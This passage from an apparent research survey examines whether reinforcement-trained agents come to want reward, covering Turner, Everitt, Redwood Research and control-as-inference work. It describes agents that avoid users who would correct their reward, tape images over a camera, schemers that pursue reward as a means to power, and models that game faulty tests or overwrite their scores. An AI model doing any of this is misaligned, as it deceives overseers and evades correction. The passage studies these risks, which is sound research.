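| Press the button, then do the task | 900 | 45 |
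| Press the button, then do nothing | 900 | 0 |

The standard agent presses the button because 900 is more than 50. The current-reward-function agent does not press it, because pressing wastes at least one step as judged by its current reward function.

This design can cause a different problem if the current reward function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent walks past, and the agent can also change the function by standing on certain squares. A standard agent changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A current-reward-function agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user so that it can keep collecting rocks.

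Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent plan as though it will always follow its present reward function. It then has no reason to avoid the user or to change the function itself. In the button example, such an agent values pressing at 45 because it assumes it will continue the task afterwards, whereas an agent that expects to stop working values pressing at 0. If pressing took no time, the first agent would be indifferent to pressing, so it might press the button by accident.

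These results hold only if changing the reward function has no useful side effects. An agent might, for example, change its reward function to convince others that it would cooperate with them.

A current-reward-function agent may also give its reward function misleading input. If the function counts the diamonds in a camera image, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. One proposed solution is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the image, since an agent that had covered its lens could still keep track of where the real diamonds were.

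Cohen objects that this works only if designers can give the agent an accurate model of the world in advance. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to learn its model, provided that its observations sometimes show how the task is going and that the reward function correctly interprets the agent's beliefs. The second condition is still hard to meet, because designers would need a reward function based on the internal states of a model the agent had learned for itself, and it would have to interpret those states correctly.

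Everitt and colleagues work out what an agent would do if it maximised one of these sums. They do not ask which sum, if any, a network will maximise after training on reward. Turner disputes the step from being trained on reward to maximising it, arguing that reward need not become the agent's goal.

### The argument from selection

A newer argument starts from the training process instead of an ideal maximiser. Training strengthens whatever in the network produced high-scoring behaviour, so motives that lead to such behaviour gain influence. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds on this *behavioural selection model*, in which a motive is assessed by how far the actions it leads to during training would increase its influence on the finished system.

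Suppose a language model learns to write programs, its reward is the share of tests they pass, and 5% of the tests are faulty. If it wants only to write correct programs, it passes 95%. If it wants reward, it can work out what the faulty tests expect and pass them all. Training will then tend to favour the wish for reward, as long as the model sometimes acts on it. But several kinds of motive could produce the perfect score:

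- *Fitness-seekers* want to gain influence through selection, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that selection would help them to get later, such as long-term power, and pursue reward as a means.
- Mixtures of narrow drives, which Redwood Research calls *kludges*, might include one habit of writing correct code and another of copying the expected answer when a test is faulty.

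Models with different motivations can score equally well, so something other than the score determines which motivation training produces. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers have an advantage over schemers because a schemer has to keep checking that reward still serves its long-term goal. If reward always does so during training, this extra reasoning is never useful and may disappear, leaving a model that pursues reward for its own sake.

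However, the same argument applies to goals other than reward. A model might aim to get a high score on the current attempt, to get a high return from a single action, or to be the model that the developer deploys. When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt and there is no discounting, the score and the return from each action are the same number, so training cannot select between a model that aims for one and a model that aims for the other.

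The differences matter for Bengio's scenario, in which the agent wants reward for all time. A model that cares only about the current attempt gains from seizing power only if it can do so before the attempt ends. A model that cares only about the return from its present action would find this even harder, because it would have to rely on its later actions to continue the plan.

Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could reveal some of these motives. Developers openly give a model control of its own training in an isolated container. A model that wants reward on the current attempt and believes the offer should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to reject it afterwards, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. Developers who keep rejecting models that maximise their reward may therefore end up with models whose motives are harder to detect.

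### Why varied tasks might favour a general motive

A mixture of narrow drives works only where the model has a drive that suits the task. On a new kind of task, its existing drives may not apply, but it could still choose actions by estimating what the grader would reward. The more varied the training, the more often this general strategy might help.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It divides a system's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds can eventually reach a perfect score, so which one comes to dominate depends on how well each scores at the start, how quickly each improves with practice, and how much of what the system learns carries over to other tasks. On a single task, reasoning about reward can come to dominate if it starts with a higher score or improves fast enough to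 overtake attempts without it.

The policy gradient gives a rough idea of why training on a variety of tasks could matter. Suppose that attempts with reasoning about reward succeed 60% of the time at first, and other attempts 50%. If a share $p$ of attempts involve such reasoning, each task pushes the system towards it with strength $p(1-p) \times 0.1$. When $p$ is 1%, the push is only about 0.001, and task-specific skill may close the gap in success rates before the reasoning becomes common. If the habit carries over fully between tasks, a hundred tasks push a hundred times as hard, while a skill that doesn't carry over still improves only through practice at its own task. If $p$ starts at 0.1%, each task pushes about a tenth as hard, so it takes roughly ten times as many tasks to have the same effect.

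*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in simulations of a toy model. With enough variety in the tasks, reward-seeking can take over even when it is very unlikely at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

That result depends on two conditions. Reasoning about reward must raise the average score at the start, and it must carry over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. The essay also acknowledges that some of its assumptions are unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without reasoning about reward does not improve attempts that include such reasoning. The essay proposes experiments to test whether real training behaves like the model. A reader of the essay commented that arithmetic probably generalises well too, though it is not reward-seeking. Varied training might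 therefore produce general skills without producing a general motive.

### Starting points and reflection

Training can strengthen only behaviour that occurs. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries early on, because strategies that are already common get more reinforcement. Language models start reinforcement learning with many habits from their earlier training on text, so a motive that would score slightly higher may never affect their behaviour often enough to be reinforced.

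Developers can also change which motives score well. If training prompts explicitly allow a shortcut, a model that takes it is still following instructions. Redwood Research thinks such techniques can help the intended motives score almost as well as any others.

Real models may not fit neatly into any one category. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current systems try to appear successful and also have narrower habits. Højmark and colleagues have begun to measure reward-seeking in coding tasks, where it is often clear what the grader checks.

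A motive that training favours may also change later. Once a system is in use, there may be no reward to seek. A reward-seeker might then behave as if it were still in training, or it might act on its other motives. Redwood Research doubts that a wish for reward would survive much reflection. A model that cares only about its current score has little reason to ensure that it keeps caring about scores, so even a weak long-term goal might gradually displace the wish for reward.

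The idea of reward also gives an agent little guidance in situations far from training, such as when the agent completely controls the process that assigns reward. Bengio's agent, which protects its reward for ever, would need a motive that lasted through such changes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests instead that if seeking reward no longer made sense for a system, it might begin to reflect on its goals and could end up with an ambitious goal that nobody had predicted.

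## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward is only what training uses to change the network. Whether the changed network has reward as its goal depends on what the changes were, which is an empirical question that the definition of reinforcement learning does not settle.

### What training strengthens

Turner's main example is somebody who eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward (*credit assignment*) and makes them more likely in similar situations. These thoughts might include "the pizza shop is nearby" and "I've ordered, so I should take out my wallet". Neither is about reward, so strengthening them does not make the person care about reward. If the person had gone because they thought "pizza will activate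 my brain's reward system", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought instead, and enough such episodes could produce someone whose main goal is reward.

Suppose a person trains a rubbish-sorting robot by pressing a button after each correct sort, and the robot later learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to do so again. Turner asks why it would want to, since everything training has strengthened so far concerns rubbish. A robot that cares about sorting rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could lead the robot to care about button presses and sort less rubbish. Everitt's current-reward-function agent reasons this way by design, but Turner expects ordinary training to produce the same reasoning.

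One might reply that the robot could think "putting this away will bring reward" early in training, and that reward would then strengthen this thought. Turner answers that a robot in a blue room could equally think "putting this away will make the wall blue". Training can strengthen either thought only if it occurs, so anyone who predicts a reward-seeking robot has to explain why the robot would have the first thought.

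Turner also rejects the argument from proofs that some algorithms find the policy with the highest return. If those proofs applied to people and there were a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world, everyone would travel there for it. The proofs for trial-and-error learning assume that the learner tries every action repeatedly, and a person or robot that did so in the real world would soon die or break.

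### A better action that training may never find

A small example shows how much learning depends on which actions the agent happens to try. An agent chooses between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 10. It keeps a *score* for each action and uses the scores to calculate the probability of picking each one, currently 0.99 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Under the policy gradient, the expected change in an action's score is proportional to the action's probability times its *advantage*, which is its reward minus the policy's average reward. The average here is $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09$.

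| Action | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −0.09 | −0.089 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 8.91 | +0.089 |

On average, training moves the agent towards action 2, but a real agent learns only from the actions it tries. The chance that it never picks action 2 in 100 tries is $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. In that case, every reward it has received is 1, so the average is also 1, every advantage is zero, and training does not move it towards action 2. If the learning rule did not subtract an average, each attempt would make action 1 more likely.

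If action 2 starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected change falls to about 0.0009, and the agent has a 99% chance of never taking the action in 100 tries. Taking over the reward button could be hugely rewarding but so rare that training never strengthens it. But the example covers only agents that learn by trying things. An agent that could work out what the button does might press it without having pressed it before.

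### Learning as selection

Evolutionary theorists describe selection in a population with the *replicator equation*:

$$\dot{p}_i = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of type $i$ in the population, $\dot{p}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes, $r_i$ is the type's success and $\bar{r}$ is the average success. A type whose share is zero stays at zero, but any other type spreads when it does better than average, even if no member of the population wants its type to spread.

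Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that a version of Bush and Mosteller's learning rule follows the replicator equation when its steps become very small. The rat with two levers shows why. If a press without food changes nothing, the probability $p$ of pressing left rises on average by $p(1-p)(0.6-0.4)/10$ per press, which is the replicator equation with a step size of one tenth. A working-paper version also covers rules with a second effect, probability matching, which occurred in the rat that settled at 60%.

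The policy gradient resembles the replicator equation but responds more slowly to rare actions. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the usual form of the policy gradient has an extra factor of the action's probability. In the example above, the probability of action 2 would grow at a rate of 0.089 under the replicator equation but only about 0.0018 under the policy gradient, about fifty times slower. Hennes and colleagues were concerned with games in which a bad action later becomes good, because a learner that has almost abandoned the action returns to it very slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) applies the same mathematics to GRPO, a common method for training language models, and describes it as a replicator flow between a model's ways of reasoning.

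Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, extend the idea from single actions to whole policies. They taught a small language model to respond to multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, picking each about half the time. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The two sets of questions were the same apart from the label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, and the model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

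The model was rewarded only for correct answers under one label, so the reward did not determine what it would do under the other. Its behaviour there depended on which characters were available. The researchers had deliberately made both available, so the experiment shows that such selection can happen but not how often it happens without such a setup.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that when two policies in a mixture of fixed policies tie for the highest reward, the ratio of the more common one to the less common one keeps growing as training removes the others. So if doing a task for its own sake and doing it for reward tie in this way, whichever motive is more common at the start extends its lead, and reward does not determine which one that is.

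### How much the starting point matters

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how far a language model's starting probabilities limit what reward can teach it. They rewarded several models from the Qwen family for producing an exact film quotation and gave nothing for a near miss:

| Model | Chance of the quotation before training | Chance after training |
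|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model was capable of the task. After it had learned the quotation from examples, the same reward took it from 42.8% to 100%.

Partial credit eased this limit. When Clay and colleagues rewarded near misses according to how close they were, Qwen3-1.7B reached almost 50%. Another Qwen model solved a competition mathematics problem 3.9% of the time. An all-or-nothing reward raised its success to 10.2%, while a reward for each correct intermediate step raised it to 92.2%. The successful solutions combined partial steps differently from the reference solution.

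So training can build new behaviours as well as select among complete ones that a model already has, provided the steps towards them are also rewarded. The same could be true of motives. A model that never thinks about its grader might begin by noticing what tests usually check, and reward could develop that habit further. But researchers can score the words of a film quotation exactly, whereas nobody scores motives directly. The experiments do not show whether motives develop in the same way.

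### Reward as a design tool

Turner also claims that a reward function is best understood as a schedule for strengthening behaviour, not as a statement of how good different outcomes are. Older work on reward design supports part of this claim.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, simulated an animal that used Q-learning in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, which stood for evolutionary success, rose by 1 for each step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the fitness each produced over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.

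The best reward function differed from fitness. It gave a hungry animal −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, so relieving thirst was rewarding in itself. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. If the penalty was too large, the animal spent too little time eating.

In a second experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding from the start. An animal with this reward spent the first half of its life opening boxes with no benefit to its fitness, so it was already opening them when the food appeared.

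Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute such results to the agent's limitations. In one of their tasks, a simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and each time it eats the worm, a new one appears elsewhere. The bird can plan far ahead, but it cannot see a worm until it reaches it or remember where it has already looked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

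| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Planner rewarded only for worms | 0.009 |
| Planner rewarded a little for worms and a lot for actions it has not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Planner that remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird whose reward exactly matched the designer's goal did far worse than one that moved at random. Rewarding it for variety made up for much of its missing memory. A reward for variety also helped in another version, where the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead. The benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach a worm from anywhere. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward that differed from its designer's goal.

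*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, a second 2010 paper by Sorg, Lewis and Singh, presents a method that adjusts the reward function while the agent is learning. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, distinguishes the designer's objective reward, which evaluates the agent's behaviour, from the reward built into the agent, which guides that behaviour.

This research shows that a good training reward can differ from what the designer wants, but not that the agent's goal differs from its reward. Sorg and colleagues call the built-in reward the agent's own goal, and their bird plans to get as much of it as possible. The results therefore support Turner's claim about what designers should use reward for, but they neither support nor undermine the claim about what agents want.

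### Two demands on reward

De Font-Reaulx finds a similar tension in theories of natural minds, where reward is supposed to play two roles. It should provide the signals from which an agent learns, so it has to be simple enough for a brain to produce from birth. It should also be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

If reward consists of innate signals triggered by things like food and injury, it can explain how people learn but not what they value. Science and love would be only ways to get more of these signals, and the ideal life would be to trigger them directly by pressing a button, which philosophers and AI researchers call *wireheading*. Reward could instead consist of achieving goals that people acquire, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. This fits what people value, but they presumably learn to have such goals, and the theory would need some earlier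 target to explain that learning.

De Font-Reaulx therefore distinguishes the reward signals that shape an agent from the goal it pursues. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, which the mind tries to estimate and maximise. The image on the retina is similarly evidence of how far away an object is, but we perceive the distance, not the image. Other evidence can also change the estimate of value. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having tasted anything. A reward signal produced by pressing a button would be like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause.

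Turner and de Font-Reaulx agree that the reward signal need not be the agent's goal. De Font-Reaulx still holds that the agent maximises one quantity, while Turner expects training to produce a collection of values about things like rubbish or friends. De Font-Reaulx's agent avoids wireheading only because it treats the signal as evidence from the start, whereas Cohen's idealised agent has to consider that the signal may be the goal.

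### Objections and replies

Some agents do search for high predicted reward. Sorg's bird does, and critics of Turner argue that any sufficiently capable planner will too. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would take control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process approaches it.

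The strength of this objection depends on what the planner predicts. The bird applies a fixed reward function to the situations it expects, so it would gain nothing by falsifying the record of worms eaten. The objection succeeds for a planner, such as Everitt's standard agent, that predicts the signal it will receive. Turner suggests that the important factor is how much of an agent's computation is search at the moment of choosing, but this is a guess.

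"Model-free" describes the training method, not necessarily what the network learns. A language model trained by policy gradient may have learned a good deal about how the world works and may use that knowledge to plan. Turner's restriction to model-free methods therefore doesn't guarantee that the essay's conclusion holds for such models.

Another objection is that researchers keep the algorithms that produce high-return policies and discard the rest, so the whole process selects for return even if a single update does not. Turner replies, much as Mikulik does, that selecting for something need not make it the agent's goal, and that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward, such as finishing the task.

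This reply works as long as an agent has to finish the task to get reward. When the tests are faulty, as in Redwood Research's programming example, an agent can get reward without finishing the task, and selection can then favour a motive that follows the reward. Turner acknowledges in the essay that training on varied tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward.

An objection about language models has changed Turner's mind the most. The 2022 essay described a hypothetical robot that started with no concept of reward. Before a language model receives its first reward, it has already been trained on text about reward, reinforcement learning and AI systems that cheat. It can therefore produce the thought "this will score well" from the start of reinforcement learning, which can then strengthen that thought.

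### What Turner has retracted and what remains

One of Turner's arguments was that a desire for reward could not become an agent's main motive, because it would have to develop early, when the agent knows nothing about reward. People seem to fit this pattern, since they care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Turner had withdrawn the argument by 2025 because language models do not fit the pattern.

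Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely. Besides having a concept of reward, a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems seek it, and may do the same because it identifies itself as one. Turner also thinks developers could easily produce a reward-seeker on purpose, for example by telling a model to maximise its reward and training it on the results.

Turner maintains three claims. The first, that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, is correct, and it is enough to refute any direct inference from "trained on reward" to "wants reward". The second, that reward functions in realistic settings do not represent goals, is too general, because the rubbish robots' reward represents their designers' goal fairly well. Designers can use a reward to express a goal, to teach, or both. The third is a forecast that ordinary reinforcement learning will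 not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal unless somebody instructs or trains them to. Turner has specified what kind of experimental result would refute this forecast.

### Pursuing reward and gaming a specification

Turner distinguishes two behaviours that researchers often call "reward hacking". The first is *specification gaming*, in which a model earns high reward through an unintended solution, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers instead of one that works. The second is an attempt to increase the reward signal for its own sake, such as a model overwriting its own score. The 2022 essay was only about the second, though many people took reports of cheating by language models as proof that Turner was wrong.

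The distinction between specification gaming and reward-seeking is sound, but the first is a behaviour and the second is a motive, so they can occur together. A model might print the answers a test expects instead of computing them because training has made this a habit, because it wants to appear successful, or because it wants reward. A model that wants reward might also write a program that solves the problem when the tests are good. Specification gaming therefore doesn't show whether a model pursues reward.

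A model's written reasoning may not show whether reward is its goal. Turner lists several possible meanings of "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model might use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeat how AI systems talk in texts it has read, want reward as a means to something else, or want it for its own sake.

Another case falls between printing the answers and overwriting the score. A model might choose every action based on what its grader will accept, yet never try to interfere with the grader. Højmark and colleagues would count it as reward-seeking. Turner also recognises that a system can pursue reward without tampering, but such a model would not refute the forecast, because a result does so only if the system tries to influence the reward signal itself.

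## The view that choosing an action is a kind of inference

Researchers who study *control as inference* treat choosing an action as a kind of inference. The agent supposes that it has succeeded and infers which actions led to the success. Someone planning a journey might do the same by imagining that they arrived on time and working out which train they must have caught.

Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) sets out the approach and credits earlier versions to Emanuel Todorov, Brian Ziebart and others. The central step is to turn rewards into probabilities by exponentiating them. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes this step as a continuation of Todorov's work on optimal control.

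### Success as an observed event

Suppose an agent habitually takes one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first has reward 0 and the second has reward 1. Levine's model adds an event called success, which has probability $e^r$ after an action with reward $r$. Since a probability can't exceed 1, we first subtract 1 from both rewards, which doesn't affect the result. Success then has probability $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, after the first action and 1 after the second.

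If success occurred, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the agent took the second action:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.37} \approx 0.23$$

The agent adopts this as its new policy, so it now takes the first action with probability 0.77 and the second with probability 0.23.

An agent that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from its habits arrives at the same policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy and $\pi$ the new one. The *KL divergence* $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty:

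$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

To find the best policy, define a candidate $\pi^*(a) = \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(a) = \beta \ln[\pi^*(a)/\pi_0(a)] + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the first formula gives:

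$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states.

In the example, $\beta = 1$ gives the probabilities 0.77 and 0.23 again. Always taking the second action would earn 1 but incur a penalty of $\ln 10$, or 2.3. As $\beta$ shrinks, the penalty matters less:

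| $\beta$ | Probability of the action that earns 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 |

Pure reward maximisation is therefore the limit of this inference as $\beta$ goes to 0. If several actions tie for the highest reward, their probabilities keep their starting proportions in this limit, whereas reward maximisation alone allows any split among them.

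When a task has several steps and the starting policy gives every action the same probability, the same reasoning replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a *soft maximum*, $\beta \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$. In the take-or-wait task, where taking is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.8, an agent waits 69% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

Inferring actions from success goes wrong when outcomes are random, because an agent that assumes it succeeded also assumes it was lucky. Suppose one action always earns −1, while another has an even chance of earning 0 or −10. Success has probability 0.37 after the first and about 0.5 after the second. If the agent is initially equally likely to take either action, it will take the gamble 58% of the time, although the gamble earns −5 on average.

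Levine's remedy is to let the inference change the policy but not the transition probabilities. The agent then takes the gamble only about 2% of the time. This makes the theory usable but less distinctive, because the calculation again includes expected reward.

As with Friedman's billiard players, the derivation shows only that the agent behaves as if it had reasoned back from success.

### Fine-tuning as updating a belief

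Developers often fine-tune a language model by rewarding responses that people like and penalising divergence from the original model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats each complete response as one action. It interprets the best policy, $\pi^*$, as the result of a Bayesian update in which the original model, $\pi_0$, supplies the prior beliefs and the reward supplies the evidence.

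Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the responses with the highest reward. For example, a model rewarded for good jokes would tell everybody the same joke. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, because the single best response is not the only one people want. They cite translation, summarisation and programming systems that became repetitive or less fluent when trained to maximise reward.

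Their argument bears on the claim that every goal can be written as a reward. Someone who wants a mixture of two equally good jokes prefers the mixture to either joke alone, which violates the independence condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. A reward could encourage variety if it depended on which jokes the model had already told, but the usual reward scores each response separately.

One can write the whole objective as a single reward by adding $\beta[\ln \pi_0(x) - \ln \pi(x)]$ to the score of each response $x$. But this reward depends on how likely the model is to give that response, so it changes whenever the model changes. Korbak and colleagues think that calling this reinforcement learning redescribes the objective without explaining why the extra term is there.

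They also argue that the method works because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without limiting divergence makes the model degenerate. Generative distributional control, which reduces a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

This conclusion is too strong, because the formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training would end if it ran to completion. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the mathematical result but notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has diverged by a set amount. Short training may therefore explain some of the variety that remains in fine-tuned models. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$.

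The penalty can also fail if the model is too simple to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. In runs from eight starting models, the share of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety fell towards zero. Other models of the same kind were closer to the target distribution, but those closest to it by one measure produced valid outputs only 43% of the time on average.

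### Training that matches a distribution of rewards

Some recent methods aim to produce a range of good answers. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained language models to give each answer a probability that rises with its reward. They present this as matching a distribution instead of maximising reward.

On six sets of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4% correct when trained with FlowRL, 43.3% with PPO and 38.3% with GRPO. But PPO did better than FlowRL on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GRPO did better than FlowRL on another set.

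FlowRL's target is the original model's probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. This has the same form as $\pi^*$, so it is also the best policy for a reward maximiser with a KL penalty. But FlowRL is trained differently, by reducing the squared error in an equation that holds exactly when the model matches the target. The equation includes the normalising factor $Z$, which a small extra network learns to estimate.

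Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that this extra network contributed little. When they replaced its estimates with random noise, average accuracy did not fall. Their own method estimates $Z$ from the answers the model has already sampled and limits the effect of extreme errors, a step called clipping. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with diversity scored by another language model from 1 to 5:

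| Training method | Average accuracy on mathematics | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | not reported |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random noise for $Z$ | 36.2% | not reported |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

The diversity scores support the idea that these methods preserve more kinds of solution. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because almost half of GFlowRL's lead over GRPO disappears without clipping, which stabilises training but is not part of the target. The lead also shrinks to 0.95 percentage points on a 235-billion-parameter model, although GFlowRL trained for only 30 steps there and GRPO for 100.

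*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that FlowRL can still settle on a single solution because it measures divergence from the model to the target, $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Suppose the target gives two solutions equal probability and the model always produces the first. This divergence is then only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The divergence in the other direction, $D(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, is infinite because the model never produces the second solution, which the target produces half the time.

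Both divergences are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so the direction matters only when the match is imperfect. Li and colleagues added a term to GRPO that approximates the divergence in the second direction within each group of sampled answers. On a set of hard optimisation puzzles, the score for solution quality rose from 40.1% to 43.9%.

Researchers disagree about why ordinary training makes a model's outputs less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximising expected return, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability so that rare successes count for more. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) attributes it to the learning process. If every correct answer receives a reward of 1, a model that gives only correct answers has an average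 reward of 1, however it divides them among different solutions. But a solution that becomes rare seldom appears in the samples, so training seldom strengthens it.

The second explanation fits better when correct answers earn exactly the same reward, because losing a solution then neither raises nor lowers the objective. Barzdukas and colleagues analysed this kind of tie.

A model can become less random by making fewer mistakes, while still giving as many kinds of correct answer. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) therefore applies the penalty only to changes among correct answers. This avoids holding the model close to its old mistakes, and it gave better results on several sets of mathematics problems than an ordinary penalty of similar strength.

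### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how living things stay alive, extends this idea. The agent has a model of its environment and a probability distribution over the states or observations it prefers. An animal that needs to stay warm, for example, gives warm states a high probability. The agent then acts to make what it expects to happen match what it prefers.

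The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which Da Costa and colleagues write as:

$$G = \underbrace{D\big(Q(s) \,\|\, C(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\,H\big[P(o \mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Here $Q(s)$ is the probability of each state if the agent follows the plan, and $C(s)$ is the probability the agent prefers that state to have. *Risk* is the divergence between these two distributions. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain the agent's observations $o$ would be if it knew the state, so ambiguity is high in fog and low in clear light.

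Suppose a rat is at a junction in a maze, and food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A sign at the junction is so worn that the rat reads "left" or "right" at random. A cold side passage has a clear sign that is always correct. The rat prefers the junction to the passage, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and has no preference about which side the food is on.

| First move | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
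|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and read the worn sign | 0.51 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Go and read the clear sign | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

The rat goes to the clear sign because doing so removes 0.69 of ambiguity and adds only 0.41 of risk. If it preferred the junction to the sign by more than two to one, it would stay at the junction.

An ordinary reward maximiser that planned ahead might also visit the clear sign, because knowing where the food is would help it choose. But it would not give up any reward to read the sign if it had no further choice to make. The active inference agent would, because the formula counts ambiguity even when the information is not useful.

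When preferences concern observations instead of states, minimising expected free energy is equivalent to maximising the sum of two values: how well the expected observations fit the agent's preferences, and how much the agent can expect to learn from them about the hidden state. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) uses this version to simulate a rat in a T-shaped maze.

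Real rats sometimes pause at a junction and look both ways, while hippocampal cells that usually signal the rat's current position fire as if it were moving down one arm and then the other. The pauses become rarer as the rat learns the maze. Pezzulo and colleagues let the simulated rat consult its memory before choosing, which delayed the food but reduced the rat's uncertainty. It consulted its memory in early trials, stopped once it was confident, and started again when they moved the food.

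The simulation shows that active inference can reproduce this pattern without a separate rule for when to deliberate. But the researchers gave the simulated rat both the option of consulting its memory and the belief that the food might move. A reward maximiser that compared the benefit of remembering with the drawback of delay might pause at similar times.

### When active inference earns the most reward

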